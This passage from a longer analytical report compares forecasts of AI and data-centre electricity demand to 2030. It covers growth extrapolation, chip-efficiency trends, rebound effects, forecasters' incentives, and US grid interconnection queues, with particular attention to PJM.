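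RAND started from almost the same base, 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025, and EPRI reports that it assumed growth of 70% a year. But when EPRI applies 70% growth it gets 140 GW worldwide in 2030, less than half of RAND's 327 GW. The explanation seems to be what each of them multiplied. EPRI applied the growth rate to the total:

10 GW × 1.7⁵ = 142 GW

RAND expected global AI electricity demand to grow by 10 GW in 2025. If each later year's addition is 70% larger than the one before, the total reaches 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030, close to RAND's figures of 68 and 327 GW. The total grows faster than 70% a year for years because the 2025 addition was about as large as all the demand that existed before it.

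The end date matters nearly as much. The second calculation gives 199 GW worldwide at the start of 2030 and 341 GW at the end, and a forecast "for 2030" could refer to either date.

Neither calculation includes any reason for growth to continue. EPRI calls its own projections "not robust evidence about future growth", especially towards the end of the decade.

### Converting investment into gigawatts

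EPRI also estimates electricity demand from spending. Bloomberg expected the largest cloud companies to invest up to $371 billion in AI data centres in 2025. If half of that pays for chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it buys around 5 million of them. Each chip needs close to 2 kW, so together they need about 10 GW, which works out to $37 billion of total investment per gigawatt.

Big companies publish their capital spending, so this input is unusually reliable. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and will probably spend 75% more in 2026. At EPRI's cost per gigawatt, the resulting total of roughly $700 billion would pay for 19 GW. Ontiveros and colleagues project that the US will add 21 GW in 2026. The match is partly luck, because the spending is worldwide, comes from only a few companies and doesn't all go to AI. Still, it suggests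 that neither figure is far off.

The conversion from spending to power use fails when prices change. In a shortage, the same money buys fewer chips, so spending can rise much faster than power use. Equipment also starts running some time after companies pay for it, and part of the money replaces old chips. The bigger question is how long spending can keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. EPRI calculates that US AI capacity will reach 50 GW by 2030 if spending grows by 40% a year, and 30 GW if it grows by 5%.

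### The projections side by side

*Build AI in America* (2025), by Claude developer Anthropic, uses two methods to estimate that AI in the US will need at least 50 GW by 2028. The first takes about half of worldwide forecasts for that year, such as RAND's 117 GW, because the US accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use. The second adds the 20 to 25 GW that Anthropic expects a handful of American developers to need in total for frontier training to at least the same amount for inference.

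The table below gives the main projections in common units. Where a forecaster gives only gigawatts or only terawatt-hours, the table converts the figure using Smith and colleagues' assumption that data centres draw half of their grid capacity on average. This assumption is rough; EPRI used 70% for AI servers. Converted figures are marked ≈.

| Forecast | Covers | Year | Capacity (GW) | Electricity (TWh a year) |
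|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | World, all data centres | 2030 | ≈216 | 945 |
| IEA, 2026 | World, all data centres | 2030 | ≈217 | 950 |
| RAND, 2025 | World, AI | 2027 | 68 | ≈300 |
| RAND, 2025 | World, AI | 2030 | 327 | ≈1,430 |
| IEA, 2025 | US, all data centres | 2030 | ≈98 | About 430 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | US, all data centres | 2028 | 74–132 | ≈325–580 |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US, all data centres | 2030 | 148 | 649 (521–843) |
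| McKinsey, 2026 | US, all data centres | 2030 | ≈173 | ≈760 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US, AI | 2028 | At least 50 | ≈220 |
| EPRI, 2025 | US, AI | 2030 | Over 50 (30–70) | ≈220 (130–305) |
| Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026 | US, data centres added from 2026 | End of 2030 | ≈236 | ≈1,030 |

McKinsey's 121 GW figure covers only computing equipment. McKinsey treats 84 GW of new equipment as 120 GW of total power, and at the same ratio, 121 GW of equipment corresponds to 173 GW in total.

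Two of the projections for the US use much the same method, but Smith and colleagues' figure of 649 TWh is about 50% higher than the IEA's 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. Their figure also fits poorly with the IEA's newer projection for the world. If both were right, the US share of the world's data centre electricity would rise from 46% in 2024 to 68% in 2030. That is possible, but it is more likely that Smith and colleagues' figure is too high, partly because they count every custom chip as American, or that the IEA's world figure is too low.

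Some forecasters have raised their figures quickly. In September 2025, 451 Research, part of S&P Global, forecast that US data centres would need 134.4 GW in 2030, according to MishTalk's blog post *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*. In 2026, S&P Global's figure was 183.2 GW, which is 36% higher, though the two forecasts may not cover the same facilities. The IEA's worldwide projection changed by only 5 TWh between its two reports, and Deloitte's forecast of 1,065 TWh, cited in Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, is fairly close to the IEA's.

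These projections differ in whether they already account for limits on power supply. The IEA allows for supply constraints in its main case, whereas Smith and colleagues deliberately leave out changes in the availability of grid power. If a forecaster has already lowered demand because power is scarce, comparing that forecast with supply will make the grid look adequate, but it won't show how much computing capacity companies would have built with more electricity.

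### What can already be scored

The IEA's 2025 projection has the best early score. It had the world's data centres growing by about 15% a year from 415 TWh in 2024. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in the first year at 17%. This is only one year out of six, and the IEA estimated the outcome itself, since nobody meters all the world's data centres. The total may also conceal a miss on AI. The IEA had projected growth of 30% a year for servers with AI chips, but electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. (The two categories overlap without being identical.)

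Berkeley Lab's 2024 study erred slightly the other way. Smith and colleagues' estimate for US data centres in 2024 is at the low end of that study's range for the year. They now expect 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the study's range for that year, but only because they estimate that growth rises from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026.

The main benchmark for forecasts of AI's demand alone is Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplied sales of each type of chip from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by its maximum rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. By this measure, the forecasts were too low. RAND's figures imply 21 GW for the same date. Anthropic cites a 2023 forecast by the equipment maker Schneider Electric of 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028, a level the industry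 passed about three years early.

Part of RAND's apparent miss comes from definitions. In an earlier estimate described by EPRI, Epoch AI assumed 1,500 watts for each H100, a chip rated at 700 watts. Using that multiple of about 2.1 instead of 2.5 would lower the 2025 figure from 30 GW to about 25. Epoch AI also counts chips that manufacturers have sold, and some of those were probably still in warehouses or waiting for power at the end of the year. If RAND meant capacity in operation, its forecast may have been nearly right.

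The 30 GW is also a maximum. Running all those chips at full power for a year would take 263 TWh, more than half of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025. Actual use was certainly much lower, because the chips arrived throughout the year and many spend much of their time idle. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) reported the maximum as actual use when it stated that AI data centres "were using about 29.6 gigawatts" by late 2025.

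Projections can also be repeated without their geographic scope. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives AI demand as 4.3 GW in the US in 2023 and 21 GW in total in 2025, and describes this as more than a fourfold increase. But 21 GW is RAND's figure for the whole world, so the report is comparing US demand with global demand.

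Anthropic's forecast that the US will reach 50 GW by the end of 2028 looks on course so far. EPRI assumes that half of the world's AI capacity is in the US, and cites a dataset of large AI clusters in which the American share is 75%. Those shares imply that the US had 15 to 22 GW at the end of 2025. Reaching 50 GW three years later would take growth of about 30% to 50% a year, slower than the recent trend. EPRI's own path, which starts from 5 GW, gives only about 8 GW at the end of 2025, so its forecast of just over 50 GW in 2030 already looks out of date.

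### Which of the old errors recur

Someone would notice today if a forecast started from a figure for total data centre use as wrong as Huber and Mills's was in 1999. Researchers have measured the power of AI servers directly, and utilities know when large loads connect to their grids. EPRI reports that xAI's training cluster in Memphis accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

The starting figure for AI alone is much less certain. EPRI used 10 GW for 2025, while Epoch AI puts it at 30 GW at the end of that year. None of the growth rates above would triple AI capacity within a year, so either the definitions differ a lot or EPRI's figure was too low. Five years of growth then multiply any error in the starting figure.

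The figures for 2030 clearly repeat the mistake behind the 2007 report to Congress and the Bitcoin forecasts, which was to extrapolate from a short boom. The mistake matters less for 2027, because the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, and many of the sites that will open over the next year or two are already under construction. The Bitcoin forecasts had no comparable evidence. But the 2007 forecasters also had evidence of real server orders, and the boom still faded. The IEA warns that the pace of building now depends on whether investors keep expecting good returns from AI.

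Andrae and Edler used data traffic as a stand-in for electricity. Forecasters who count chips avoid this by multiplying the number of chips by the watts each one draws. Those who start from investment only partly avoid it, because the electricity used per dollar isn't fixed, just as the electricity used per gigabyte isn't. Efficiency also affects chip-based forecasts differently from traffic-based ones, because a more efficient chip still draws its rated power. It matters only if it changes how many chips companies buy or how hard they run them.

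In 2016, Berkeley Lab assumed a fixed yearly rise in server power. Smith and colleagues instead count future high-end chips in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, so a chip with twice the silicon counts as two. Their method works as long as silicon supply limits how fast chips are made. If manufacturers expand that supply faster than IDC expects, their forecast will be too low.

### Doubts about the boom, and who gains from each number

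Jonathan Koomey, who corrected Mills in 1999, is still among the best-known sceptics. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) compared reports of "explosive" growth with the available data. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a guide for regulators written with the energy group Gridlab, warns of a long-standing tendency to overestimate information technology's energy use. Developers may be filing inflated or duplicate requests for power, and nobody knows how much computing people will want or how efficiently companies will supply it.

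Koomey doesn't deny that growth has returned. His point about duplicate requests is a strong objection to utility forecasts built from those requests, but it has little force against forecasts based on chip counts, because a company that asks five utilities for power still buys only one set of chips. The historical tendency is weaker evidence than it was, because Koomey's own group forecast too little growth in 2016.

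Amory Lovins, who challenged Mills's sources in 1999, worries that if the demand never arrives, other customers could be left paying for power plants that nobody needs. He wants regulators to require developers to guarantee their payments for power, backed by bonds or insurance. An insurer would then have to price the risk of default, and that price would be a forecast from someone with money at stake.

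McKinsey agrees that the requests are inflated, at nine times the demand it expects, but still thinks overbuilding is unlikely. Its reasons are that AI models keep improving, well-financed operators with customers under contract are doing much of the building, and the largest cloud companies have raised capital spending by about 50% a year since 2022 while keeping strong margins. Even if AI disappoints, McKinsey argues, other customers would buy the new plants' power, since 50 to 75 GW of old coal and gas capacity will probably retire by 2030.

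That last argument is a better reply to Lovins than to Koomey, because it gives a reason to think new power plants won't be wasted but no reason to believe that AI will need them. McKinsey also calls demand through 2030 "relatively certain", which is hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' range of 521 to 843 TWh, or with its own finding that 71% of organisations report negative outcomes from putting AI into use.

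Overestimating electricity demand hurts different people than underestimating it. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that high forecasts can lead to wasteful investment and higher bills, while low ones raise the risk of blackouts. Grid planners have reason to forecast high because they would be blamed for a blackout, while advocates for household customers have reason to prefer lower forecasts.

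Most organizations that publish high forecasts stand to gain from them. In its report, Anthropic asks the government for faster permits, access to federal land and new transmission lines, which are easier to justify if 50 GW of demand is coming. The utilities that fund EPRI generally earn returns on what they build. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the models behind its forecast, and McKinsey advises companies on the investments it describes. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics projects that AI will require 75 to 100 GW of new US generation by 2030, mostly from natural gas, and identifies institutions and regulation as the main obstacles, a conclusion that gas producers would welcome.

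Sceptics have interests too. Koomey and Lovins have spent decades arguing that efficiency would hold demand down, so a collapse in AI demand would vindicate them. Berkeley Lab and the IEA have less obvious stakes, although the US Department of Energy funds Berkeley Lab and governments fund the IEA.

This is a reason to prefer evidence that companies had to spend money to produce, though it doesn't show that any of the numbers are wrong. A company loses nothing by overstating its needs in a policy paper, but it loses a great deal if it buys $30 billion of chips and buildings that it can't use.

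### How plausible the two test cases are

Smith and colleagues' central projection comes close to the lower test case. They expect AI servers to use 55% of the 649 TWh that US data centres consume in 2030. Adding cooling and losses brings this to about 405 TWh, an average of 46 GW. If the sites use half of their capacity, as the study assumes, US AI data centres would have about 93 GW of capacity. The study's assumptions about busy and idle servers give a similar result. AI servers would draw at most 46% of their rated power on average, so running all of them at rated power would take at least 100 GW.

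Other evidence supports the same conclusion. McKinsey's projection of 120 GW of new total power by 2030 covers all data centres, but AI probably accounts for most of it. The US had 15 to 22 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, and would reach 100 GW at the end of 2030 with growth of 35% to 46% a year, well below the recent 64%. The US therefore looks somewhat more likely than not to need 100 GW of capacity by then, though average use could be nearer 50 GW, or about 440 TWh a year.

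The higher case of 250 GW requires growth of 62% to 76% a year for five years. Of the projections above, only the one by Ontiveros and colleagues comes near it. Their projected additions of about 236 GW would bring AI capacity to 250 GW if nearly all the new data centres served AI. At EPRI's rate of $37 billion per gigawatt, the 84 GW due in 2030 alone would cost about $3.1 trillion, over four times what the largest technology companies are spending in 2026. Reaching 250 GW by the end of 2030 is unlikely but not absurd, since forecasts of AI capacity have recently been too low more often than too high. It is less likely still by the start of 2030, when even SemiAnalysis's figures imply only about 170 GW.

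## Allowing for efficiency

Chips that do more calculations per watt let companies add computing without adding power in the same proportion. A simple identity links the three quantities:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in computing per watt

Since 2024, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year. Each year's new chips therefore need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

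This rate applies to yearly additions, but if it held, total power would soon grow just as fast. The 15 to 22 GW of AI capacity the US had at the end of 2025 would become roughly 270 to 400 GW by the end of 2030, above even the higher test case. It's hard to see who would pay for that, so the trend will probably slow, as it already has from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

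The identity also works backwards. Given a rate of efficiency improvement, it tells us how fast US computing capacity would have to grow to reach each test case by the end of 2030:

| Yearly gain in computing per watt | Yearly growth in computing for 100 GW | Yearly growth in computing for 250 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8–1.9 times | 2.1–2.3 times |
| 40% | 1.9–2.0 times | 2.3–2.5 times |
| 60% | 2.2–2.3 times | 2.6–2.8 times |

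At the current 40%, computing would have to keep growing at close to its present rate for five years to reach the higher case, or slow to about a doubling every year to match the lower one.

Data from OpenAI fit the 40% figure fairly well. The company reported about 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the same period, which implies that computing per watt rose about 34% a year. But Epoch AI derived the computing figures partly from the power figures, so this isn't an independent test. Records for the largest single site imply a gain of just over 40% a year, since the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten.

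### Chips and number formats

The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the improvement at 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, and says it is gradually slowing as transistors become harder to shrink.

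The gains also come in jumps. In Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia's H100 is rated for 1.8 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as its predecessor, the A100, and Google's TPU v6e for almost 2.8 times as many as the TPU v5e. A forecaster who measures efficiency over one product cycle could easily get a rate far too high or too low.

Chips may have become more efficient mainly by storing numbers in fewer bits, rather than through smaller transistors. Numbers with fewer bits take less energy to move and multiply. According to the National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, credits most of the past decade's gains to the move from 32 bits per number to as few as 4.

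If Dally is right, much of the historical trend came from using fewer bits per number, and that source of gains will run out. A chip's speed usually rises in inverse proportion to the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times faster. Four bits can be halved only twice more, and AI models may not work well with so few. Companies that still use 8-bit numbers can gain one more doubling by moving to 4. That gain wouldn't appear in the growth figures above, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in 8-bit operations.

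Those figures also come from specifications, and useful output can grow faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore produced almost 1.8 times as much agent output. With a 40% gain in computing per watt, agent output per watt rose roughly 2.5-fold.

Manufacturers advertise much larger numbers. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that its Blackwell chips produce up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation, Hopper, when running the model DeepSeek-R1. This is a best case for one model. Even if that gain were typical, putting 50 in the identity's denominator and leaving the numerator at 2.5 would be wrong, because the 50 counts output and the 2.5 counts operations.

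### The rest of the data centre

Better chips reduce a site's power needs less than their ratings suggest, because GPUs use only about 40% of its power. By the multipliers given earlier, other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips, use another 22%. Switches and management computers outside the servers use 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the rest.

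If a new GPU did the same work on half the power and the other computing equipment stayed the same, the whole site would use only about 29% less power, even allowing for less cooling. Networking and memory therefore have to improve too, and the IEA finds that moving data takes a growing share of AI systems' energy. Agents may push the GPUs' share down further, because they also call databases, search tools and other ordinary software. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports that Amazon told investors in early 2026 that this kind of work was driving "massive CPU demand".

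AI data centres have little left to save on cooling. Smith and colleagues expect the yearly average power usage effectiveness of these sites to fall only from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030, which would cut total electricity use by less than 1%. Even a site with no overhead would use only 13% less than the 2024 average. By comparison, moving from 1.6, typical of an older site, to 1.2 saves a quarter. Sites could save more at peak, when overhead is higher, but operators settle most of the peak overhead when they choose a location and a cooling system, and changing either later is expensive.

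Higher utilisation reduces the energy a server needs per unit of work but raises its total electricity use. If an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, as Smith and colleagues assume, and a busy one draws all of it, then a server that works 20% of the time averages 36% of its rated power. At 40% utilisation, it does twice the work and averages 52%. Energy per unit of work falls by 28%, but the server uses 44% more electricity over the year.

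Higher utilisation can therefore raise a forecast in terawatt-hours while lowering the gigawatts needed for a given amount of work. The effect on gigawatts usually matters more for grid connections and power plants. Companies can't fill all their idle hours while they serve people who mostly ask questions during the day, but agents that run without anyone waiting for an answer could do more of their work at night.

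### Algorithms that need less computing

Developers can also get the same result from fewer calculations. Research cited by the IEA estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. This is much faster than chips are improving.

Some of the savings come from better training methods and from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Others come from how finished models are run. Companies process many users' requests together (batching), reuse work that several requests share (caching), or have a small model draft text that a large one checks (speculative decoding).

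Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But price is a poor measure of energy use because it also reflects competition, cheaper hardware and profit margins. The steepest falls are also for particular performance milestones.

None of this appears in the identity as written, because it counts operations without asking what they achieve. A longer version includes it:

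power = number of tasks × computing per task ÷ computing per watt

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a task only if the task stays the same. Frontier developers have mostly used them to build stronger models, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Dividing projected power demand by the full 2.8-fold gain would therefore give a forecast that is far too low.

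### Energy per prompt and per agent task

The best-known evidence of falling energy use comes from Google, which reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, down from 33 times as much a year earlier. Google counted the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines in reserve, and cooling, as well as power losses. It left out training, networks outside its data centres and users' own devices.

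Chips improving at 40% a year would account for a factor of only 1.4 in the 33-fold fall, leaving a factor of about 24 for other changes, mainly to the models and how Google runs them. The fall also implies that the median prompt used almost 8 Wh in 2024, which is a high starting point. Another fall of the same size would bring the median to 0.007 Wh, so this was probably an unusually good year. The median also describes an ordinary text prompt, so a small number of very demanding requests could use most of the energy without changing it.

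Other estimates for simple questions are similar, once we allow for differences in what they count. Ostrovsky's estimate is the highest, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and the IEA's is the lowest, partly because it counts only the GPUs.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, Google, 2025 | 0.24 | Chips, servers, idle machines and cooling |
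| Average ChatGPT query, OpenAI, 2025 | 0.34 | Not specified |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, Ostrovsky, 2026 | 0.6 | Includes a share of development |
| Text from a medium-sized model, IEA, 2026 | 0.05 | GPUs only |
| Text from a large model, IEA, 2026 | 0.31 | GPUs only |
| Agent task with reasoning, IEA, 2026 | 50 | GPUs only |

An agent task with reasoning, in which the model works through many intermediate steps, uses about 1,000 times as much energy as a simple answer from the same medium-sized model. Using an agent without reasoning, or reasoning without an agent, takes between 1 and 8 Wh. A user who switches from one chatbot question to one agent task with reasoning would therefore still use about 30 times as much energy after an efficiency gain as large as Google's 33-fold improvement.

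The 50 Wh figure is a rough estimate, and the true figure for a typical agent task could easily be ten times higher or lower. The IEA scaled it up from measurements of an openly available model under standard test conditions, and companies run their own systems more efficiently. The IEA also assumed four to six calls to the model per task. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts agent workflows at 20 to 100 turns, which would take considerably more energy.

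Even a heavy user's AI electricity consumption is modest. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie doubles the IEA's figure to 100 Wh per task to cover the rest of the data centre, and considers someone who runs 24 such tasks a day. That person would use 2.4 kWh a day, about 7% of the average American's electricity use.

If people sent 10 billion text prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each used a generous 1 Wh, the total would be 3.65 TWh a year. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, so simple prompts would explain only about 2% of it. Agents can't explain the rest either, because at 100 Wh per task they would have to do about 4 billion tasks a day, more than the 2.5 billion daily prompts reported for ChatGPT in mid-2025.

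Ritchie suspects that much of the electricity goes to AI that people hardly notice, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. Training, experiments and video must also use some, but companies don't publish a breakdown. Without one, we can infer very little about AI's total demand from even a large fall in energy per chatbot prompt.

### Why electricity use was flat in the 2010s

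Masanet and colleagues' estimates for 2010 to 2018 imply that each year the world's data centres did about 26% more computing and got about 25% more computing from each unit of electricity, so their electricity use barely grew. Under the identity, use can rise because computing grows faster than efficiency, so a rise since then doesn't by itself show that efficiency has failed.

The efficiency of AI hardware is now improving by 40% a year, which is faster than the older figure, though the comparison is loose because the older figure covers whole data centres and the newer one covers leading chips. But computing is now growing by 150% a year instead of 26%, and efficiency gains that could offset the earlier growth cannot offset this.

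Part of the earlier improvement also came from moving the work of many underused servers onto one, a saving that a company can make only once. Suppose ten ordinary servers are each busy 5% of the time and draw 30% of their maximum power when idle. Together they use as much electricity as 3.4 servers at full load. Virtualization lets one server do all their work at 50% utilization, drawing 0.65 of its maximum power and saving about 80% of the electricity.

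Mytton argues that the biggest energy savings came from the move to cloud data centres, which AI companies can't repeat because they put their chips in efficient facilities from the start. Future savings will have to come from chips, models and better scheduling, but they can still be large. Mytton doubts the highest demand forecasts because companies have a strong financial reason to find these savings.

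### The rebound argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more things. The IEA and many others expect AI to follow the same pattern. Cheaper computing makes new uses affordable, and total energy consumption rises if use grows faster than energy per task falls.

The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Taken literally, those figures mean that AI did about 15 times as much work that year, measured in tasks of a fixed kind. The major providers reported only three times as many active users, so each user would have accounted for about five times as much work.

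That is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one. AI models also became much more capable in 2025, and people would have used them more even at the old cost. Nobody has measured how much less people would have used AI if efficiency had not improved. Most chatbot users pay nothing per message, so they benefit from lower costs mainly through longer answers, better models or higher usage limits.

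Another problem is that power costs only about a tenth as much as chips, so halving the electricity per calculation would lower their combined cost by less than 5%. Total electricity use would rise only if this small price cut more than doubled demand for computing, which is hard to believe. A strong rebound requires the whole service to get cheaper, as it does when a new chip or algorithm produces more output per dollar as well as per watt. Better cooling alone should therefore mostly reduce electricity use.

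An exception is a company that already has more chips than it can power. If it saves 10 MW on cooling, it will use that power to switch on more chips, and its consumption won't fall. So when electricity is the binding constraint, efficiency gains lead to more computing, and the rebound is complete almost by definition.

Some kinds of demand may also have a natural limit. The IEA calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. If people read everything AI wrote, demand for text would eventually level off however cheap it became. Agents weaken this limit because most of their output goes to other software or back into their own work.

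### Holding AI's power flat

To stop AI's power use from growing, efficiency would have to improve far faster than it does now. Computing per watt would have to rise 2.5-fold a year, instead of 1.4-fold, just to keep the computing capacity added each year from needing more power than the previous year's addition. Even then, total power use would keep rising by the same number of gigawatts every year.

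Holding the total flat is harder still. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so the average efficiency of all installed chips would have had to triple within the year. New chips can't achieve this alone while the old ones keep running. Suppose companies retired a fifth of the stock, which is roughly what a five-year lifetime implies if the stock isn't growing. The new chips would have to replace that fifth and supply twice the original stock on top, using only the power that the retired chips had freed:

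(0.2 + 2) ÷ 0.2 = 11

If a fifth of AI chips were replaced, the new chips would have to be about 11 times as efficient as the old ones. The real requirement would be higher, because most AI chips are less than two years old and far fewer than a fifth are due to retire.

A power cap wouldn't stop computing from growing, though. If AI's power supply froze at today's level, companies could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, and at current rates of improvement their computing would eventually grow by about 40% a year. Over five years it would increase about fivefold, compared with almost a hundredfold if it grew 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the same power would do nearly four times as much useful work each year as the year before. That is probably too optimistic, because developers need a lot of computing for the experiments that lead to better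 algorithms.

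## Reading connection queues and utility load forecasts

Efficiency won't hold AI's power use flat, so new data centres and new power plants both have to connect to the grid. Forecasters often judge whether they can from two waiting lists. The interconnection queue lists power plants waiting to supply electricity to the grid, while large-load requests come from data centres, factories and other big users that want to draw electricity from it. News reports call both "the queue", so a report of a long queue could refer to possible supply or possible demand.

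Neither list can be taken literally, because developers will never build most of the projects on it. The plants waiting to connect at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 2,061 GW, well above the 1,318 GW of all existing US plants. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, reported 226 GW of large-load requests in November 2025, more than two and a half times its record demand.

### From application to power plant

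A power plant's developer applies to the grid operator for a connection, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land. The operator then studies a group of projects together, works out which lines and substations they would overload, and divides the cost of upgrades among the developers. Developers can withdraw between rounds of study, once they have seen their share of the cost. Those who stay sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that gives the plant the right to connect. They still need permits, financing, equipment and a buyer for the power.

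Many projects leave the queue during the studies. In the group covered by PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), 216 of 306 projects reached the second round and 130 reached the third. The main studies in the three rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in all. A later group of 533 applications took longer. According to GridLab's *PJM’s Queue “Progress” Is Actually a 25 GW Indictment*, developers filed them in 2020 and 2021, and PJM finished the second round in June 2026, by which time 255 projects had withdrawn.

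PJM now asks for more money upfront, and its studies are supposed to take one to two years. The first group under these rules drew 811 applications, but almost a quarter were gone before PJM studied them. PJM accepted 715, and 617 were left when the studies began in September 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026).

The best national figures come from *Queued Up*, Berkeley Lab's yearly count of the queues. The American Public Power Association summarises the July 2026 edition, which covers the period to the end of 2025:

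| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Capacity waiting | 2,061 GW, down 10% in a year |
| Solar | 773 GW |
| Storage | 749 GW |
| Natural gas | 253 GW, up 86% in a year |
| Wind | 220 GW |
| Capacity with a draft or signed agreement | 536 GW |
| Median time from request to agreement | Well over 3 years |
| Median time from request to operation | Over 5 years |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 that was operating by the end of 2025 | 13% |
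| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 that had withdrawn | 75% |

The median time from connection request to operation rose from under two years to over four, according to the previous edition, Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025). PJM has been slower than most. RMI's *PJM’s Speed to Power Problem and How to Fix It* puts the average wait there at under two years in 2008 and over eight in 2025.

If 13% of today's queue were eventually built, the country would gain about 270 GW of nameplate capacity, spread over many years. As a rough estimate, applying PJM's ratings to the whole country, the solar, storage and gas in that 13% would provide only about 90 GW of accredited capacity, plus some from wind.

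The 13% completion rate may be too low for the plants now joining the queue, because more of them burn gas. Gas projects are completed at much higher rates than solar, storage or wind projects, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). But a gas project with a connection agreement may still wait years for a turbine.

The queue is also shrinking. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025, and Interconnection.fyi counts another 245 GW withdrawn in the first half of 2026 against 224 GW added. It credits, probably correctly, federal reforms adopted in 2023 to push weak projects out sooner. A shorter queue doesn't by itself mean more electricity, though. The capacity that starts operating is a better measure of new supply, and Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* puts it at 50 GW or more in 2025.

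### PJM's approved but unbuilt plants

A signed agreement is weaker evidence of a future plant than it sounds. Nationally, more than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing.

PJM has published enough data to track what happens to projects in its queue. Power Magazine quotes Jason Connell, PJM's head of planning, who wrote in March 2026 that PJM had signed agreements for 103 GW since 2020. Only 23 GW had gone into service, and another 54 GW had cleared PJM's process and needed nothing more from it. Developers have presumably cancelled most of the remaining 26 GW or so, though that figure is rough because PJM sometimes counts agreements it has offered as well as those developers have signed. PJM had processed 294 GW of projects to reach these agreements, so only 8% of the capacity it processed was running.

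The unbuilt total has since fallen to 51 GW in PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) and 49 GW by the end of September. PJM says many of these projects "are either not being built at all" or face delays from state permits and supply chains.

Sources disagree about who is to blame for delays to new power plants in PJM. Connell argues in PJM Inside Lines' *As Interconnection Reform Sees Success, PJM Focuses on Post-Study Obstacles* that the queue can't be the main problem, because agreements keep being signed while fewer plants come online. Glen Thomas, who heads a trade group for PJM's power producers, wants data centres to sign contracts for the output and utilities to build transmission, according to the summary of *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026). Developers also complain that utilities take several years to complete simple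 grid upgrades.

PJM's defence is only partly convincing, because long waits in the queue caused some of the delay that came after it. St. John's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* cites Abraham Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University who interviewed developers for a 2024 report. Many had stopped work on permits and equipment because they had no idea when PJM would finish processing their projects. By the time it did, inflation had changed the projects' economics.

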